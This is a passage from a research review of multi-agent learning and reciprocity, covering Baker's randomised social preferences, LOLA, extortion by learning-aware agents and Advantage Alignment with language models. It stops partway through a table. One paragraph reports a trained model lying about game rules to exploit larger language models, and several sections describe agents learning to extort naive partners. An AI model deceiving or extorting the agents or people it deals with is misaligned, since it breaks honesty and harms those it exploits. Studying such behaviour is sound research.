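| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In populations of pure altruists, where every agent favored leaving the apples to others, most agents worked for the group while a few ate the apples and took nearly all the reward. Mixed populations avoided this, and their typical agent earned more in both games. The best amount of concern for an agent to have therefore depends on how much the other agents have.

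*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) continues this line of work by combining a weight on others' rewards with a preference for fairness. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also continues it, estimating such weights from agents' behaviour. It assumes that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which excludes the conditional concern that defines the Bayesian Reciprocator.

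All these methods need agents to know each other's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Its agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use the same predictions to judge how others are doing. Agents learned to cooperate this way in three games, but the effect of a given kind of concern varied a great deal.

In a five-agent version of Cleanup, agents that valued others' true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents averse to inequality, using their own estimates and a forecast of each agent's future rewards, collected about 12 per cent less but shared the apples and the work almost equally. Their cooperation collapsed when each agent could see only part of the map, because the forecasts became misleading. In a version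 of Harvest, inequality-averse agents that knew the true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired penalties at one another, and the group's total was −1,935.

Mohamed and colleagues tuned the strength of concern for each game and group size, and McKee and colleagues used a different strength in each of their two games. So an agent can apply a fixed concern for others in any game, but the amount that works in one game may fail in the next. Later researchers have tried randomising how agents share rewards in each episode instead of choosing one setting. The Bayesian Reciprocator needed no retuning between the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, because its concern changes with its beliefs. But its games were much easier, since it was given the payoff of every option and did not have to learn how to help.

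### Rewarding reciprocity itself

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained "imitator" agents alongside a selfish agent and rewarded them for matching how nicely it behaved. One version of the imitator learned to estimate how much each of the selfish agent's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own future reward. It used this estimate to score both agents' recent behaviour, and lost reward in proportion to the square of the difference between the scores. Because the imitator copies the effects of actions rather than the actions themselves, it can play tit-for-tat in games whose moves aren't labelled as cooperation or defection. The method works only if both agents have the same possible actions and payoffs.

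In Cleanup, a selfish agent that trained with four imitators began to lead regular cleaning trips, and the imitators joined in. Eccles and colleagues then put several copies of this selfish agent together without any imitators and let them continue learning. The copies soon cleaned less and earned less, because the selfish agent had learned to cooperate only with partners that reciprocated.

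## Does training on randomised rewards produce reciprocity?

The reinforcement learners described so far cooperated because researchers had added a fixed concern for others, or a bonus for imitation, to their rewards. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) instead varied how small neural networks shared rewards from one training episode to the next, then tested them in a game where each earned only its own reward. Baker found that they returned cooperation and punished defection. This is early work, but it is more direct evidence than the fixed-preference studies on whether varied rewards lead agents to reciprocate.

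### Random relationships, seen through noise

Baker calls the method randomised uncertain social preferences. Each episode starts with a random division of the agents into groups. Every combination of group sizes is equally likely, so when there are only two agents, they share a group in half of the episodes and are each alone in the other half.

Each agent in a group gets a random weight for its own reward and another for each other member's reward. The program draws these weights between 0 and 1 and scales them so that each agent's weights add up to 1. In a group of two, if the program draws 0.8 for Alice's own reward and 0.4 for Bob's, she receives two thirds of her own reward plus one third of his. Bob's weights are drawn separately, so his share of her reward may be much larger or smaller than one third.

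For each weight, an agent sees a noisy reading and an uncertainty level that measures how noisy the reading is. The levels vary independently between zero and a maximum that Baker sets for the experiment. Alice may therefore know almost exactly how much she shares with Bob while Bob has very little idea, and neither can see how certain the other is.

For the test, Baker tells every agent, without noise, that it keeps all of its own reward and gets none of anyone else's. The agents can play this selfish game without further training because the reward weights are an input to the network.

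Baker starts with a learner that plays half its games against a partner that always defects and half against one that plays tit-for-tat. It learns to do what its partner does. Selfish learners that train against each other rarely face such a mix, because they usually all end up defecting. Sharing rewards at random makes some partners cooperative and others not, so an agent that doesn't know which kind it has must judge by what the partner does.

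### When cooperating pays during training

Baker's prisoner's dilemma has R = 2, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 4, which makes it a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its partner's reward and 1 − w on its own. Cooperating lowers its own reward by c and raises its partner's by b, so its total in a single round changes by:

wb − (1 − w)c = w(b + c) − c

This is positive when w exceeds c/(b + c), which is one third here. In the example above, Alice neither gains nor loses by cooperating.

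Cooperating is the better single-round move for a given agent when the weight w exceeds one third, which happens in three eighths of episodes. The two agents share a group half the time, and when they do, w exceeds one third if the number drawn for the partner is more than half the number drawn for the agent itself. With separate draws, that happens three times in four. The average w over all episodes is one quarter, so an agent that ignored everything it saw would lose half a point on average by cooperating in a single round. Training therefore doesn't simply reward agents for cooperating with everyone.

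Sharing does make cooperation easier to start in a repeated game. Against a partner with degree of reciprocity r, each act of cooperation changes the agent's own reward by 4r − 2 in the long run, and the partner's by 4 − 2r. With the average weight of one quarter, the total change is:

¾(4r − 2) + ¼(4 − 2r) = 2.5r − 0.5

Cooperating is then better than defecting when r is above one fifth, whereas a selfish agent needs a partner with r above one half. Random sharing therefore lets learners benefit from cooperating with partners who reciprocate only weakly, which gives reciprocity a chance to grow before everyone has learned to defect.

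### How uncertainty can lead to reciprocity

An agent might copy its partner even if it never thinks about future rounds. For example, suppose Bob knows nothing about his weights, while Alice knows hers exactly and cooperates only when her weight on Bob's reward exceeds one third. Bob can then learn about their relationship from her move.

| What Bob has seen | Chance that they share a group | Bob's expected weight on Alice's reward | Bob's gain from cooperating once |
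|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Alice cooperated | 100% | 0.5 | +1 |
| Alice defected | 20% | 0.1 | −1.4 |

Alice would cooperate only if she and Bob shared a group, so when she cooperates, Bob can infer that he probably has a substantial share in her reward. His best response is to copy her. This closely resembles the Bayesian Reciprocator, which helps a partner once it is confident enough that the partner is of its own kind. But Bob's reward includes concern for Alice only in some episodes, and he has to work out which ones.

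The calculation doesn't explain why Bob would open by cooperating, since he loses half a point by doing so. It also doesn't explain what happens in the test. Once Bob knows that he has no share in Alice's reward, he loses 2 points by cooperating, whatever she has done, and he can gain only if she responds in later rounds.

In the conference reviews published with Baker's paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one referee asked why cooperation persists under these conditions and suggested that a selfish agent cannot rule out that its partner is uncertain, believes they are a team, and will cooperate. This is plausible because a selfish agent often meets uncertain partners during training, and they respond to what it does. With a continuation probability of 0.9, it gains by cooperating with any partner whose r is above about 0.56. Baker cites a similar result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, who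 showed that uncertainty about a partner's payoffs or strategy can sustain cooperation even in a game of fixed length.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

During training, each episode had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. Test episodes lasted exactly ten rounds. Agents could see the round number and both players' last moves, but not when the game would end. Baker repeated each experiment ten times.

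Agents trained with ordinary selfish rewards defected against copies of themselves. Agents trained with randomised sharing learned to cooperate with their copies, and learned faster when the maximum uncertainty was higher.

An agent that always cooperates would also do well against its copy, so Baker tested the agents against one partner that always defects and one that always cooperates. They defected more often against the partner that always defects, which is evidence of reciprocity. They also showed restraint towards the partner that always cooperates, although defecting would earn an agent 4 points per round instead of 2. However, an agent cannot know that this partner will never retaliate unless it tries defecting.

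These tests show much less about generosity. Baker did not report how the agents responded to one accidental defection by an otherwise cooperative partner, so they might forgive it or retaliate for the rest of the game.

### Which parts of the method matter

Baker also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes. In the ablation with the clearest result, both agents received the same noisy readings and the same uncertainty levels, so they were still uncertain, but neither knew anything the other didn't. These agents never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting. We would expect this from the example of Alice and Bob, because Bob learns nothing new from Alice's move if he has seen everything she has.

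In another version, the agents were equally uncertain but had separate readings. They learned to cooperate with each other, but they reciprocated less strongly and often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Differences in how much agents know therefore seem to help them learn when to stop cooperating.

Baker then made the sharing more equal. In the most extreme version, group members had almost identical weights, so w was close to one half whenever two agents shared a group. With no uncertainty, agents trained this way never learned to reciprocate. They always knew whether they were playing for themselves or for a team, and in either case the best single-round move didn't depend on the partner's behaviour. With the original, unequal sharing, one agent is above the threshold and the other below it in three eighths of the episodes where they share a group. The agent below the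 threshold would rather defect, so its partner has a reason to make its own cooperation conditional.

More uncertainty made reciprocity appear sooner at every degree of equality. But Baker's measure here was lenient, because it counted agents as reciprocal if, over the ten rounds, they defected at least one more time against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

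In most of the experiments, each agent also had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced during training by an earlier version of itself, which made reciprocity much more stable. This gave the agents more varied partners, which can promote cooperation even when rewards are fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for example, learners without diverse opponents ended in mutual defection.

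### Reputation among three agents

Baker next tested indirect reciprocity, in which an agent responds to how its partner has treated others. In each round, two of three agents were picked at random to play the same prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. Each agent had a random identity for the episode so that the others could recognise it.

In the first test, each trained agent watched until the final round and then played an opponent it had never faced, which either always defected or always cooperated. The agents defected much more often against defectors than against cooperators, so they had learned to use what they saw. Agents trained with selfish rewards did not learn this, and neither did those trained with random sharing but no uncertainty.

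In a second, harder test, the trained agent played a few rounds with another trained agent, watched that agent play a defector, and then played both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its former partner and defect against the defector. In some runs it cooperated up to 60 per cent more with its former partner, but its choices were far from perfect. It learned to distinguish the two only when training included both uncertainty and many past opponents.

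This is weaker evidence of reputation than the first test, because the agent had already played one of the two and could have favoured it for that reason alone. However, a good partner should retaliate against the defector, so an agent that only tracked recent defections might have mistaken the partner for another defector. Baker later found that reputation emerged much more reliably when some weights were negative, so that agents sometimes gained from each other's losses.

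### Teams in Prisoner's Buddy and Oasis

Two other environments tested whether agents could form lasting teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents who choose each other earn 2 each. If Alice chooses Bob and he doesn't choose her, she loses 2 and he gains 1. Anyone who sits out earns nothing unless someone chooses them.

With two players this is a stag hunt, but adding a third can tempt players to switch partners. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, she earns 3 points instead of 2, with 2 from the new partnership and 1 from Bob's choice, while Bob loses 2.

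Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with randomised sharing formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the episode, and these pairs were more stable when training included more uncertainty. Teams were less stable when Baker randomised sharing among all five agents without dividing them into groups, which suggests that the groups helped teach agents to pair up. Of the seven ways to divide five agents into groups, three include at least one pair, and one of those is the ideal arrangement of two pairs with one agent left over.

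Oasis is a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for only two. Agents earn a point for each step they stay alive and lose 100 points when they die, then return to the game. They can eat or attack each other. Two agents do best by controlling the food together, but each may have an incentive to attack a partner weakened by fighting.

Baker reports that agents trained with randomised sharing earned more and died less often than selfish agents. With high uncertainty in training, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition against it. Agents assigned to permanent teams did better still, so the learned coalitions were imperfect. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer saw little difference in rewards or deaths in the submitted draft, but the final paper reports an improvement in both.

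Lasting teams are not necessarily evidence of reciprocity. An agent may stay with a partner because the partner returned its cooperation, or because neither can find anyone better. In Oasis, two agents also cooperate largely by keeping the third from eating.

The method also produced cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest, with total rewards comparable to those of earlier methods. Uncertainty made no important difference there, although it mattered a lot for reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma, so the agents may have cooperated for some reason other than reciprocity. Baker measured the group's reward but did not test how agents treated partners who stopped cleaning or took too many apples.

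### How much the rewards varied

Baker's result is good evidence that learners can acquire reciprocity without being rewarded for it directly. It is much weaker evidence that they learn a rule they can apply to new games, because Baker trained separate agents for each environment and tested them in the same one. The selfish payoffs used in the test were also within the range used in training. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, half of all training episodes had exactly these payoffs, although the agents were usually uncertain whether a given episode did.

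The payoffs also varied less than they seem to. The table shows one agent's rewards at different weights on its partner's reward. R stays at 2 and P stays at 0 at every weight.

| Weight w | T | S | Kind of game for this agent | Best single-round move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | prisoner's dilemma | defect |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | prisoner's dilemma | defect |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0 | threshold | either |
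| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | harmony | cooperate |
| 3/4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | harmony | cooperate |

In every donation game, greed and fear disappear at the same point as w rises, so the agents never faced the rewards of a snowdrift game or a stag hunt. The benefit, the cost and the continuation probability also stayed the same throughout training. The agents learned to deal with varied relationships, but they never had to decide whether reciprocity still makes sense when the cost of cooperating rises or the game gets shorter.

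Reciprocity was also a profitable equilibrium in the selfish game, because the continuation probability of 0.9 was well above c/b. The agents may therefore have learned only to find this better equilibrium, which selfish learners miss. To show that they follow reciprocity as a rule across games, they would have to reciprocate even where it lowers their reward.

An anecdotal observation at the end of Baker's paper suggests that the behaviour depends partly on how certain agents think their readings are. In most environments, agents generally did better in the selfish game when told that their readings were very uncertain, even though the readings were accurate. Being told this shouldn't matter much if they had learned a fixed rule of reciprocity. The result makes more sense if they are still partly judging whether their partner is a friend.

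The referees raised some of the same concerns. One objected that Baker had tested the prisoner's dilemma with only one set of payoffs, and another that Baker had compared the method only with selfish learners. The meta-reviewer found the method simple and compelling but was unsure how robust it was. A comparison with learners whose concern for others is fixed would have been especially useful, because it could show whether the weights need to vary.

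### Training across more games

Other researchers have varied rewards more widely, though usually for different purposes. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) looked for cooperative strategies that ordinary learning misses. They considered a stag hunt in which two players who hunt the stag together earn 4 each, but a player who hunts it alone loses 10. Hunting hare earns 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. They proved that, with these payoffs, a standard learner with a random starting point discovers joint stag hunting at most about 16 per cent of the time.

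Reward randomisation trains a separate pair of agents on each of many random payoff tables, then tries all the resulting strategies in the original game. With ten random tables, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt stag together is over 99 per cent. The method also found cooperative strategies in more complex games, including a simplified version of the online game *Agar.io*, where players grow by eating smaller cells and can eat each other.

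Random rewards make cooperation easier to discover here. But no agent in this first stage has to learn one rule for all the rewards, because each pair trains on only one version. Tang and colleagues used separate agents because they found that a single agent trained on all the versions tended to settle into one kind of behaviour. This problem is not inevitable, since Baker's agents used a single network and still adjusted to different partners.

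Tang and colleagues then trained another agent against a selection of the strategies they had found. In *Agar.io*, they tested it with opponents that switched between cooperation and competition halfway through. After a cooperative opponent turned competitive, the agent earned 0.7 on average, close to the 0.8 of a purely competitive agent and better than the −0.2 of a purely cooperative one. After a competitive opponent turned cooperative, it earned 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the purely competitive agent and 3.6 for the purely cooperative one. The agent had learned to respond to its opponent, but its own rewards were the game's original ones throughout training.

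DeepMind trained agents on far more games in XLand, a simulated 3D world where the layout, the objects and each player's goal kept changing (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games, some competitive, some cooperative and some mixed. Agents could see their own goals but not the other players', so, like Baker's agents, they had to act without knowing how much their interests overlapped.

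Stooke and colleagues tested how the final generation of agents behaved at 13 stages of its training. In one new game, an agent could use either of two equally convenient objects, one of which the other player might want. With more training, agents more often chose the object that avoided a conflict, even though on average this didn't necessarily increase their reward. This looks like a social habit carried over from other games, but an agent can avoid conflict without reciprocating.

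Stooke and colleagues also built a version of chicken in which agents could cooperate or try to dominate. Later versions of the agent cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated early versions more. This may not be reciprocity, because the early versions were also less capable, and they suggest that cooperation may be harder with a weaker partner. A test of whether agents return cooperation would need to compare how they treat equally skilled partners who behave differently.

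*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) has agents play public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pool that grows and is then shared. The games differ in how well individual and group interests align, and agents may be uncertain about this. The study tests whether reputation, added agents that steer the others towards cooperation, and extra internal rewards still promote cooperation under such uncertainty. This is useful for evaluating those mechanisms, but higher contributions alone wouldn't show that agents had learned to reciprocate across games.

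### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would train a single network on many repeated games and show it each game's payoffs and continuation probability. Without that information, the network couldn't tell the games apart and would have to use one rule for all of them. Two players would be enough. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses only two-player games because a defection can then come from only one opponent, and a player can punish that opponent specifically.

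The experiment should compare four groups of agents, trained on either one game or many, with either selfish rewards or randomised sharing. It also needs a control group that trains on one game with selfish rewards but plays against saved partners from the randomised groups. If the control group learns to reciprocate as well as the randomised groups do, varied partners explain the result, and agents don't need varied rewards of their own.

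After training, the researchers would test every network on payoffs absent from its training, such as donation games with a higher c/b or a whole class of snowdrift games. At first, the partner should cooperate at random in half of the rounds. How often the network cooperates after each type of move would then give p and q, which measure reciprocity and forgiveness. The researchers should focus on the early rounds, because a selfish network has no reason to cooperate once it detects that its partner plays at random.

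A final test would vary the continuation probability in games against tit-for-tat. With Baker's payoffs, cooperating does at least as well as defecting only if this probability is at least one half. At 0.3, a cooperator expects about 2.9 points and a defector 4. A network that has trained on both long and short games and chooses whichever strategy earns more should stop cooperating when the probability falls below about one half. If it still returns cooperation at much lower probabilities, in games whose payoffs and length it can see, it is probably applying a general rule of reciprocity.

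## Is it varied partners that make learners cooperate?

In Baker's experiment, random sharing gave each agent a different stake in its partner's reward from one episode to the next, but it also meant that some partners cooperated and others didn't. If varied partners are enough, learners whose own rewards never change should learn to reciprocate too.

### Why independent learners defect

An independent or "naive" learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its own strategy to earn more. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners in a repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. (The paper's payoffs are all 2 lower than those given here, which doesn't affect the incentives.) They discounted future rewards by 4 per cent per round, equivalent to a continuation probability of 0.96, which is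 well above tit-for-tat's threshold of one half. But the learners ended up defecting almost all the time and averaged 0.02 per round, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 1. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had reported similar failures in 1996.

Learners that start near cooperation can still lose it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studies players that can inspect each other's policies. In it, naive learners that started close to a reciprocal strategy began to lose cooperation after a few hundred learning steps.

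Foerster and colleagues' solution, LOLA, gives the agent a model of how its partner learns. The agent assumes that its partner is about to take one naive learning step, and adjusts its own strategy to earn more after that step. In symbols, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two strategies and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected payoffs:

naive learner: increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA: increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

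The number η is the size of the partner's step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can influence what its partner learns.

A simplified case shows why this leads towards tit-for-tat. Suppose the partner cooperates in a share x of rounds and learns only by changing x. If the agent has degree of reciprocity r, the partner gains 2r − 1 for each unit increase in x, and the agent gains 2 − r. LOLA's rule then gives:

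effect of raising p: −x + 2η(2 − r)

effect of raising q: −(1 − x) − 2η(2 − r)

A naive learner uses only the terms without η, which are the payoff lost by cooperating more often, so it lowers both probabilities. If x is one half and r is zero, a LOLA agent raises p whenever η is above one eighth, and it always lowers q. It learns to return cooperation and to punish defection because both make its partner learn to cooperate.

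LOLA agents paired with each other averaged 0.94 per round, and most played something close to tit-for-tat. This surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). LOLA agents also took advantage of naive learners, earning 0.72 per round to the learners' 0.46.

*COLA* (2022) points out that when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is naive. LOLA's results also depend on how the agent represents its strategy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the original results for strategies stored as a short table of probabilities. With neural networks instead, LOLA agents often learned to defect, especially if cooperating meant giving up a lot of reward relative to the benefit. Zhao and colleagues got more reliable reciprocity by limiting how far an agent's behaviour, rather than its parameters, could change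 in one update.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why methods like LOLA work. It studies "learning-aware" agents, which remember many successive games with a partner and so can see how the partner changes between games. The payoffs are again b = 2 and c = 1.

Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. The simplified case above helps explain this. A naive partner learns to cooperate as long as r is above one half. Once it always cooperates, an agent that never forgives earns 2 − r per round and the partner earns 2r − 1. The agent therefore does best in the long run with r only slightly above one half, which gives it almost 1.5 and its partner almost nothing. A higher r makes the partner learn faster, so an agent with limited time has to choose an intermediate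 value.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative. An extortioner has to reward cooperation to some extent, or its victims wouldn't cooperate, so two extortioners give each other a reason to cooperate. Suppose both return cooperation three quarters of the time and never forgive. Each faces a partner with r = 0.75, above the threshold of one half, so each earns more by cooperating more.

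Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other from the start ended up defecting. They needed naive learners in the group to make extortion worthwhile. In mixed groups, even agents that began as unconditional defectors learned to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this explanation on LOLA by changing how many of the partner's learning steps the agent looks ahead. The agent imagines a partner that starts with the real partner's strategy and then learns. After a few steps, the imagined partner still resembles another extortioner, and agents that looked this far ahead learned to cooperate. When the agents looked many steps ahead, the imagined partner resembled an ordinary naive learner, and the agents tried to extort each other and both earned little.

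### Training in a mixed pool

This explanation still requires two kinds of learner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced the naive learners with fixed random strategies. Each learning agent is a small network that reads the history of the current 100-round game. It plays half of its games against another learner and half against a random memory-one strategy. The researchers drew each strategy's probabilities of cooperating, including one for the opening move, uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent must infer what kind of partner it has from that partner's moves.

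Weis and colleagues used two learning methods, and the learners came to cooperate with each other under both. The first was standard reinforcement learning. The second trained a network to predict moves and rewards, then used it to simulate the next 15 rounds and favour moves with better predicted results.

They can't have learned this by copying the random strategies, which mostly reward defection. With b = 2 and c = 1, always cooperating earns more than always defecting only if it raises the partner's rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. In a long game, only about 7 per cent of random memory-one strategies respond that strongly.

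Weis and colleagues ran two ablations, and the learners ended up defecting in both:

| Partners in training | Does the agent know which partner it has? | Result between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random strategies | no | cooperation |
| Learners and random strategies | yes | defection |
| One other learner | yes, there is only one kind | defection |

The agents in the middle row met the same range of partners as the cooperative ones, but before each game they received the random strategy's probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. Varied partners are therefore not enough. Agents learn to cooperate only if they also have to work out which partner they have met. This resembles Baker's finding that agents defected when both had the same information about their relationship.

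The ablation with one other learner is slightly less clean for the prediction method, because Weis and colleagues also changed what its network first trained on. They replaced the usual 200,000 games between random strategies with random sequences of moves. The standard method had no such pretraining and gave the same result, so the change probably didn't matter much.

### From adapting to being extorted

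Weis and colleagues then tested each step of their explanation separately.

An agent first trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner during a game and switch to the best reply. This is in-context learning, because the network's weights stay the same throughout the game.

Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. An agent that adapts within a game has the same weakness as a naive learner, because a partner can teach it to cooperate by returning only part of its cooperation. With the prediction method, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than mutual cooperation yields but more than its partner earned. With the standard method, it earned about 1.25, although its strategy looked less like ordinary extortion.

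Finally, they trained two of the extortioners together. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and updates to their weights then reinforced the change. In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. Agents have to stay adaptable to play against the random strategies. This adaptability leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and the learners' attempts to extort each other end in cooperation.

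This is good evidence for the explanation, but the last step is less reliable with the standard method. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. The pairs no longer played against random strategies, so they may have lost the pressure to adapt that sustains cooperation in the mixed pool.

The experiment also used only one game with one set of payoffs, and no independent team seems to have replicated it yet. The agents cooperated conditionally, since they mostly defected against random strategies that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. But these tests give little evidence about generosity, such as whether an agent would forgive a single defection by a partner that had cooperated for 50 rounds.

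### Language models become greedy

Large language models have learned from human writing, and developers have trained them to be helpful, so they don't start with random strategies and might avoid the drift to defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each model trained against copies of itself in one of three ten-round games.

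The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Piche and colleagues labelled the moves A and B and left out the game's name, so that models couldn't simply recall advice about it.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see these values. The players simultaneously propose how many of each item to keep. If together they ask for more than there is, they share the items in proportion to their requests.

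In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message before they make their proposals. The hands and proposals become public after the round, so players can find out who lied.

Trust-and-Split has the payoff structure of a donation game. If both players ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, it gives up 5 points and its partner gains 50, ten times as much. The players can expect to have the losing hand equally often, so both have a lot to gain from reciprocity.

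Standard training still led to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out earning more than it would have by always defecting, then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Like the naive learners in the 2020 study, the language models did not stay cooperative after starting that way.

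### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues prevented this by changing the learning rule. They used Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* as a simpler descendant of LOLA. A move's advantage is how much better a player can expect to do after it than the player would on average in that situation. Standard training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ in round t with:

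A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S

S = the sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k) over all earlier rounds k

A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount factor that gives recent rounds more weight. S is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. The rule therefore reinforces moves that help the partner when S is positive and moves that hurt the partner when S is negative.

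Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent can now help its partner by giving up some of its own reward, so that A₁ is −1 and A₂ is 3. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 1, then S is 0.9 and the total is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.9, or about 1.4, so training makes helping more likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the total is about −3.4 and training makes helping less likely.

This rule builds in something close to reciprocity, whereas the agents in the mixed pool learned only from their own payoffs. It isn't quite reciprocity, because S measures how well the agent has done and not who was responsible, a difference that matters more in larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies a version for any number of players to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. In this version,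 the agent's own past advantages multiply every other player's advantage equally, so the formula doesn't distinguish players who helped the agent from those who harmed it.

Piche and colleagues chose a different strength β for each game. They found that if β is too high, agents can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### How the aligned models played

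In the prisoner's dilemma, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to cooperate with copies of itself and with an unconditional cooperator. Against an unconditional defector, it lost the first round and then defected. The table shows average points per round in the other two games, with the partner's points in brackets.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model with its copy | 109.8 | 41.6 |
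| Aligned model with a cooperator | 134 (102.7) | 44.9 (37.1) |
| Aligned model with a greedy agent | 82.0 (86.5) | 26.2 (30.0) |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with a greedy agent | 68.3 (141.7) | 17.5 (50.6) |

Aligned models did much better with each other than greedy agents did with each other, and they lost far less to greedy agents than unconditional cooperators did. They also took some advantage of cooperators, as the Bayesian Reciprocator does. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

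Piche and colleagues also trained a new model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed opponent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. In a single run, another learner exploited GPT-5 nano in a similar way. Against a fixed aligned model, learners could not gain such an advantage and learned to cooperate instead.

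That is strong evidence that the aligned policy makes cooperation profitable for a selfish learner. But training did not always work. Two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended in greedy play, which lowers the averages in the table. All three attempts with another model, Olmo3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages, which a company would not normally have for a partner owned by another company. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* tries to remove this requirement by having the agent learn from its own reward and a model of its opponent.

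### Partners or learning rule?

Piche and colleagues also added some variety among partners by having an aligned model play half of its training games against an earlier version of itself. Their ablations, with three runs each, show the effects of the alignment term and the earlier versions separately. The last row gives the level of greedy play that standard training approached.

| Alignment term | Earlier versions as partners | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
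|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| yes | no | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| no | yes | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| no | no | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Playing against earlier versions of the model made no real difference without the alignment term. With it, they were essential in Split No-Comm and unnecessary in the other two games. This is consistent with the mixed-pool result, because earlier versions of a model that is becoming greedy are probably too similar to force it to work out whom it is facing, whereas random strategies respond in very different ways. Past opponents made reciprocity more stable in Baker's experiments, but they also came from training in which agents had different stakes in each other's rewards.

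Neither approach is clearly better. The mixed pool needs only ordinary selfish learning and varied partners, but the evidence comes from small networks in one simple game. Advantage Alignment works in richer games with language models, but it requires a special learning rule and more information. Both show that learners can become reciprocal without varied rewards. But every training run used only one type of game, so they don't show whether varied rewards would also work without varied partners, or whether either method teaches a rule that works in many games. Wolfe and Plotkin found that variety in learning rates can matter too.

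### Crossing varied rewards with varied partners

Baker's payoffs, b = 4 and c = 2, are twice those that Weis and colleagues used, so one experiment could combine the two designs without changing the dilemma, using the same network and standard learning method throughout. The table shows the combinations and what the existing experiments suggest about them.

| Rewards during training | Other learners as partners | Learners and random strategies as partners |
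|---|---|---|
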